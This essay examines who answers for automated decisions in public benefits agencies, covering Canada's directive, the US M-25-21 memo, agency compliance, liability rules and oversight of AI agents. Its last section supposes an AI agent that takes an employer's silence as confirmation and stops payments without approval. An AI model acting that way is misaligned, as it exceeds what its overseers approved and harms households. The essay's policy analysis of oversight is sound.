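Free legal help can raise the number of appeals. In *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026), National Legal Aid welcomed 14.7 million Australian dollars over two years for people challenging NDIS decisions, and noted that appeals had more than doubled since 2023–24. The money will help people who know they have a case, but people who believe the computer must be right won't ask for a lawyer.

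### Reopening similar decisions

Through one person's appeal, an agency can find an error that affects other cases too. Correcting a number that an assessor mistyped helps only the person who appealed, but if the software misread a diagnosis, it probably did the same for everyone with that diagnosis, including people who never appealed.

When an appeal reveals a fault in an automated system, everyone else affected by that fault is entitled to the same remedy as the person who won. The only difference is that she complained, perhaps because she had a lawyer or a persistent relative. The others have no practical way to discover the fault themselves, but once the agency knows of it, it can search its records for them. Agencies often defend automated decisions as a way to treat like cases alike, and by that reasoning an agency that corrects one case should correct the rest.

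Suppose 400 of the 1,000 errors come from one misread diagnosis. If a tenth of those people appeal and 80% of them win, 32 get the right result and the other 368 don't. A search finds 500 people with the diagnosis, some of whom got the right result anyway. Checking all 500 files at $300 each costs $150,000, or about $408 for each of the 368 people helped. Hearing their appeals separately at $1,500 each would cost $552,000. Doing nothing would save the agency money because most of the 368 would never appeal, but part of that saving would be money it owes them.

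A check is worth its cost when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a file contains an error, *h* is the harm of leaving that error in place, and *c* is the cost of the check. When the chance of an error is about 80% and a check costs $300, the harm has to exceed $375. If only 3% of the files were wrong, it would have to exceed $10,000. Losing care can easily be that serious. A $3 rounding error falls far below either threshold, so the agency should pay everyone in the group without checking.

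The US Social Security Administration used to refuse disability benefits to children whose conditions did not match or equal those on an official list, although adults in the same position could get an individual assessment. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. The agency then offered to reconsider the claims of hundreds of thousands of children it had refused since 1980, and more than 100,000 of them got benefits. Reviewers inside the agency could not have helped those children earlier, because they had to apply the same list.

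Reopening past decisions takes staff away from new applicants, who may have been waiting for months. It can also unsettle people who were content with their results. When Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy, some people got too many hours of home care. An agency that finds such people should not demand money back for its own mistake, since they may have spent it in good faith. It could leave their hours unchanged until the next regular assessment and immediately raise the hours of people who got too few.

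Similar cases are harder to identify when the system is a learned model. The agency can run the corrected model on its old cases and list those whose results change, but retraining may change thousands of results for reasons unrelated to the appeal, so people should check a sample before the agency changes any decisions. The agency can do this only if it has kept each person's original answers and a working copy of the version that decided the case.

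## Settling in advance who answers for the system

Before anything goes wrong, an agency has to assign someone to keep the system's past answers and software versions, and settle who may correct a result, change the rule and switch the system off. Otherwise the first complaint will reach a clerk who can do none of this.

### Matching power and punishment

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a public body should hold someone accountable for a decision only if they have some discretion over it and want to avoid punishment. A worker in a moral crumple zone faces punishment for a decision but has no discretion over it.

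Their argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials accept tight limits on what they may do and in return carry little blame for following the rules. A benefits office that takes away a clerk's discretion and then disciplines her for the results imposes the limits without giving her the protection from blame that should come with them.

The office can't make the software accountable instead. Threats don't reliably influence a program, because anyone with access can delete its memory or rewrite whatever made it respond to them. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when people treat a machine as responsible and so overlook that no human is answering for it. They attribute ethics sinks to choices about the technology and the institution, so an office that has one could have chosen differently.

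They also require that a public body use AI only where this harms neither its faithful execution of the law nor its long-term stability, and only if its staff can check that the system works. Staff can do this without understanding how a model works internally. If a program marks where two documents disagree, for example, a person can check the result by reading both. Predictions are harder to check. A caseworker who reads that a household has an 83% chance of having been overpaid can't confirm the figure from one file, so someone has to compare many predictions with what investigators later found.

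The reverse principle, that everyone with discretion should face punishment, should be applied more carefully. Judges have wide discretion, but people generally can't sue them for a wrong ruling, because a frightened judge might rule for whoever could hurt her. A caseworker who risked a reprimand for every mistaken override would stop overriding the system. Both should still have to give reasons, and someone else should be able to reverse their decisions. Punishment makes sense if they were dishonest or careless, or refused to explain themselves.

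People who choose a system or write its rules can fairly be held more accountable than the frontline staff who relay its decisions. They have time to take advice, and one mistake can affect thousands of households. But they often escape consequences. Most of the officials at fault over Robodebt did, because they had already left the public service. An agency can record who approved a system, and the law can require those people to explain the approval even after they leave.

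### A benefits office with a purchased model

Suppose a small country's benefits office pays housing support to 60,000 households. It buys a model that predicts which households it has overpaid, and the software stops a household's payments if its score reaches 80 out of 100. The table shows who can do what on the day the system starts. The office has not appointed a rule owner, who would be the official in charge of the model's purpose, the facts it uses and the cut-off score.

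| Position | Change one result | Change the rule | Stop the system | Explain | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | | By regulation, in about a year | | To parliament, in general terms | |
| Rule owner | | | | | |
| Vendor | | Retrains the model every quarter | | | Up to one year's fee, to the office |
| Operations manager | | Sets the cut-off | | To the minister, about savings | |
| Caseworker | | | | To the household | May lose her job |
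| Reviewer | Can only recommend | | | Whether staff followed the procedure | |

Many of the empty cells are harmless. A caseworker shouldn't rewrite the rule, and a minister who could restore a single household's payments might do it for a friend. But it is a problem that nobody can change an individual result or stop the system, and that nobody has to compensate a household. The caseworker also has to explain a score without being able to see how it was produced, and she may lose her job over it. The vendor, which changes the model every three months, risks little.

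Suppose one retraining makes the model treat student grants as undeclared income, so it wrongly stops payments to 40 households every working day. A caseworker notices on the third day. Under this arrangement, the mistake continues until the next retraining, about 60 working days after the last, and harms about 2,400 households. If the manager could switch off the automatic stops that evening, the mistake would harm 120.

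The office could fill the gaps like this:

| Position | Change one result | Change the rule | Stop the system | Explain | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | | Sets its purpose and limits | Can order a stop | To parliament, why the country uses the model | Asks parliament for money if claims exceed the budget |
| Rule owner | | Approves the cut-off and every retraining | Decides when to restart | To the public, the rule and its known faults | From the office's running costs |
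| Vendor | | Only with the rule owner's written approval | Must stop when asked | To the rule owner and reviewer, in confidence | Repays the office for faults in the model |
| Operations manager | Corrects wrong facts within a day | | Pauses it at once | To staff, any fault that affects their cases | |
| Caseworker | Restores payments for 30 days while the manager checks | | Can request a pause | To the household, the reasons and who can help | |
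| Reviewer | Replaces any result | Reports faults to the rule owner | Can pause it for a group of cases | To the household, in writing | Orders back payments |

The caseworker's new power to restore payments is deliberately small. If the average payment is $600 a month, a mistaken restoration costs the office about $600, so there is little to gain from bribing her. The restored payment still keeps the household in its home while someone reviews the file.

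The rule owner should be one named person, with a deputy for her holidays and a successor when she leaves. A committee would be easier to fill, but each member could assume that another was watching. But if the minister orders the rule owner to keep a faulty system running, she, like the frontline staff, would take the blame for failures she could not prevent. She therefore needs the authority to keep the system off after a pause, and the minister should have to put any decision to overrule her in writing.

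### What relaying staff need

Some offices, such as outsourced call centres, will still have staff who only relay a result, and those staff need a truthful script. In about ten seconds, an agent could tell a caller, "A computer model estimated that we had overpaid you, so your payments have stopped. I can't change that, but the corrections team can, and I can put you through now."

The script helps callers only if the corrections team can correct the decision. If the team can merely confirm that payments have stopped, the caller has waited in a second queue for nothing. A manager can check what the team can do by calling the number herself with a made-up case.

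Staff also need somewhere to record that a result looks wrong. In a disagreement log, a worker notes the case, the result and the reason for the objection. The rule owner then has to reply in writing by a deadline, say 20 working days, so that entries aren't ignored. The owner can change the rule, keep it and give reasons, or ask for more facts. Entries not answered by the deadline go to the reviewer.

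The log can't measure how often the system is wrong, because staff will report the cases that upset them and an exhausted team may report nothing. But each entry is dated, so it can protect a worker if her employer later blames her for the result.

Recording a disagreement can also get a clerk into trouble, since a vindictive manager could use the entries to identify everyone who disagrees with management. Whistleblowing laws typically protect people who report crimes or dangers, and may not cover a clerk who merely thinks a cut-off is too low. The employer should therefore promise that entries will not count against staff in appraisals. If it disciplines someone soon after they make an entry, it should have to prove that it had another reason. Knowingly false entries should not get this protection.

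American aviation has a long-running scheme of this kind. Pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. In a benefits office, the reviewer could similarly pass the substance of each entry to the rule owner without naming the staff member who made it.

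### Canada's directive

Few governments have written rules that assign duties in this much detail, but Canada comes fairly close. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, responsible for each federal system. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials, more transparency, and better testing and monitoring among the changes.

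The official has to complete an impact assessment before the system starts. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from level I, where decisions have little effect and people can quickly reverse that effect, to level IV, where decisions can do permanent harm.

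Under the 2023 text, software could decide alone at levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. A level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Officials who broke the rules could face personal consequences. Requiring more senior approval for systems that could do more harm fits the idea of matching power to punishment quite well.

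The directive covers fixed rules as well as learned models. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by having a clerk approve each result. The 2023 text also required departments to keep every released version of a vendor's software, which could let them rerun an old case. The government kept the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it.

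The text was weaker on what happens after a decision. Officials had to tell people about any existing way to challenge it, but didn't have to create one. They had to train staff to review and explain the system, but no rule entitled a worker who disagreed with a result to an answer.

### The American memo on high-impact AI

The White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules on AI use for American federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, applies its strictest duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit.

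Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. People affected must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer has waived a requirement in writing.

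| | Canada (April 2023 text) | United States (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule software | Included | Excluded if people wrote all the rules |
| What brings in the stricter duties | The score on a questionnaire | An official's view of how much the decision rests on the AI |
| Who takes responsibility | The assistant deputy minister for the programme, or someone the department's head names | The official who signs to accept the risk |
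| Human final decision | Required at levels III and IV | Not generally required |
| Staff who disagree | No duty to answer them | The agency must use their feedback but need not reply |

An American version of Robodebt could fall outside M-25-21, because Robodebt averaged income using a rule that people had written. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a person who never got a human review can't sue the agency for violating the memo.

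Having an official sign for the system is a good idea because people will know whom to ask for later. OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. The official who signs should also be able to stop the system, because otherwise the agency has only chosen someone to blame.

A later memo from the government's personnel office, OPM, shows how an agency can avoid the stricter duties. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the review is the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group,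 objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably still strongly influence who gets the job.

OPM's reasoning is sound if the official actually does the review. But people often defer to a system's advice, and the agency would need testing and monitoring to find out whether its own officials do. Under OPM's reading, the agency can skip both on the assumption that its officials don't defer to the system.

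### Whether American agencies complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

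Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot. These changes may well have been correct, since an AI office assistant is seldom used to decide anyone's rights.

The Department of Homeland Security was harder to defend. It updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that its border agency had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted the safeguards it had listed. Its immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", a stage exempt from most of the requirements, although the tool had been in use since September 2025. The department also marked the appeal process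 for a new airport screening tool as "not applicable", although a traveller whom officers stop because of the tool would probably want to appeal.

Agencies also differ widely in how many of their AI uses they label high-impact. The health department labeled two of nearly 450, while Veterans Affairs labeled 59%, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Their work differs, but both deal with people's health, so differences in how officials read the definition probably explain some of the gap.

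Inventories show only what agencies report about themselves. In September, ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reported that an inspector general had reviewed the paperwork for five high-impact systems at the IRS, the tax agency, and found no impact assessment for two and no record of data-quality tests for four. Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data. They may have, but without a record nobody can hold them accountable for that claim. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026.

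Five systems are too few to represent the roughly 3,600 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025, a figure from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The evidence also concerns documents, and an agency could complete every form while leaving calls to its appeal line unanswered.

### Who pays when nobody was careless

A named rule owner who tests her system carefully will still wrong some people. Under fault-based liability, the deployer must compensate them only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability requires it to compensate them for the harm its system causes even if it was careful.

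Suppose the benefits office has tested its model as well as anyone could, and the model still wrongly stops payments to 500 households a year. Even after the office pays the arrears, each household has lost about $2,000 in late fees, loans or moving costs, a total of $1 million. The model saves the office $800,000 a year in wages. Under a fault-based rule, the office owes them nothing more and keeps the model, although the households lose more than the office saves. Under strict liability, the office would have to cover those losses, so it would lose $200,000 a year by keeping the model.

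If the model saved $3 million, the office would keep using it, compensate everyone it harmed and still be $2 million better off. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both rules can make people careful, but strict liability also makes them consider the harm that care doesn't prevent when they decide how much of a risky activity to take on.

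This works only if the households get the money. If only one in ten households claims, the office pays $100,000 and keeps the harmful model. The office should pay compensation automatically whenever it corrects a result. A public body also spends taxpayers' money, so its managers may not care what it pays. Paying the compensation from the office's budget for running costs would give them a reason to care without taking money from other claimants.

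A stronger objection is that strict liability could push the office back to a worse way of making decisions. If caseworkers without the model wrongly stopped payments to 900 households, the harm would be $1.8 million. If the rule covered only software, the office could avoid liability by having caseworkers decide without the model, so the same rule should cover human decisions. Managers might also raise the cut-off until the model caught hardly any overpayments, because households complain about payments that stop and not about payments that wrongly continue. Strict liability would therefore probably cost the public some money in missed overpayments.

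Strict liability requires agreement on what counts as a wrong result. That is easy if the software wrongly counted a student grant as income, and much harder if two nurses disagree about how many hours of care a man needs. Strict liability for deployers seems the better rule for demonstrable errors of fact or calculation, because the household can't see the model or prove carelessness, while the office chose to use the model. For disputed judgements, a fault-based rule is more workable. In both cases, whether an official deserves discipline should depend on what she did.

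### When an AI agent takes many small steps

So far the benefits office has had a model that only scores households, and officials can test the scoring before they approve it. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and chooses its own steps. Asked to check a household's income, it might search tax records, email an employer, get no reply within a week, take the silence as confirmation and stop the payments. The office may have approved searching records, sending emails and stopping payments, but nobody approved treating silence as confirmation.

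Small errors also add up. If an agent takes 20 steps on a case and gets each right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes only about 82% of cases without a mistake. At 500 cases a day, having people approve every step would mean 10,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, these would occupy more than ten people full time, and most of them would soon approve steps without checking them.

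Public bodies mostly supervise software in a way that doesn't suit this. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. Separate units for matters such as data protection and security approved projects at set moments, for example when a project began or added a feature, and oversight generally didn't continue after that. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before these units saw them. Six people, all recruited through one training course, can't represent the public sector, but the pattern is familiar.

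Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. They want screens that show frontline staff what an agent is doing in the terms of their own work, and separate tools for technical teams. They recognise that staff are already overworked and tend to see oversight as a burden. A caseworker who has to watch 40 agents on top of her own cases is back in the crumple zone, because she has no time to use her authority to intervene.

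*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer has the staff to keep a human in the loop. He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and continuously monitor the networks and tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection still wanted humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, which leaves the adult responsible for the consequences.

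Rojas's limits are sensible for security, since an agent that can't reach the payment system can't stop anyone's payments. But network monitoring won't reveal that an agent with permission to stop payments did so for a bad reason. Reading the alerts also takes skilled people, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the federal audit office GAO, found that staff cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled people.

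The benefits office could assign its few staff to the decisions where human review matters most. The agent could search records and draft letters on its own, but a caseworker with time to read the file would have to approve anything that stops or reduces a payment. Each week the reviewer could check 200 finished cases in full, including those where the agent did nothing, since leaving a claim unanswered can also harm someone.

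The approval should depend on those checks. If seven or more of the sampled cases (over 3%) contain a serious mistake, the agent loses its permission to handle claims until the rule owner has found the cause and signed again. The same should happen when the vendor replaces the underlying model, even if the product keeps its name.
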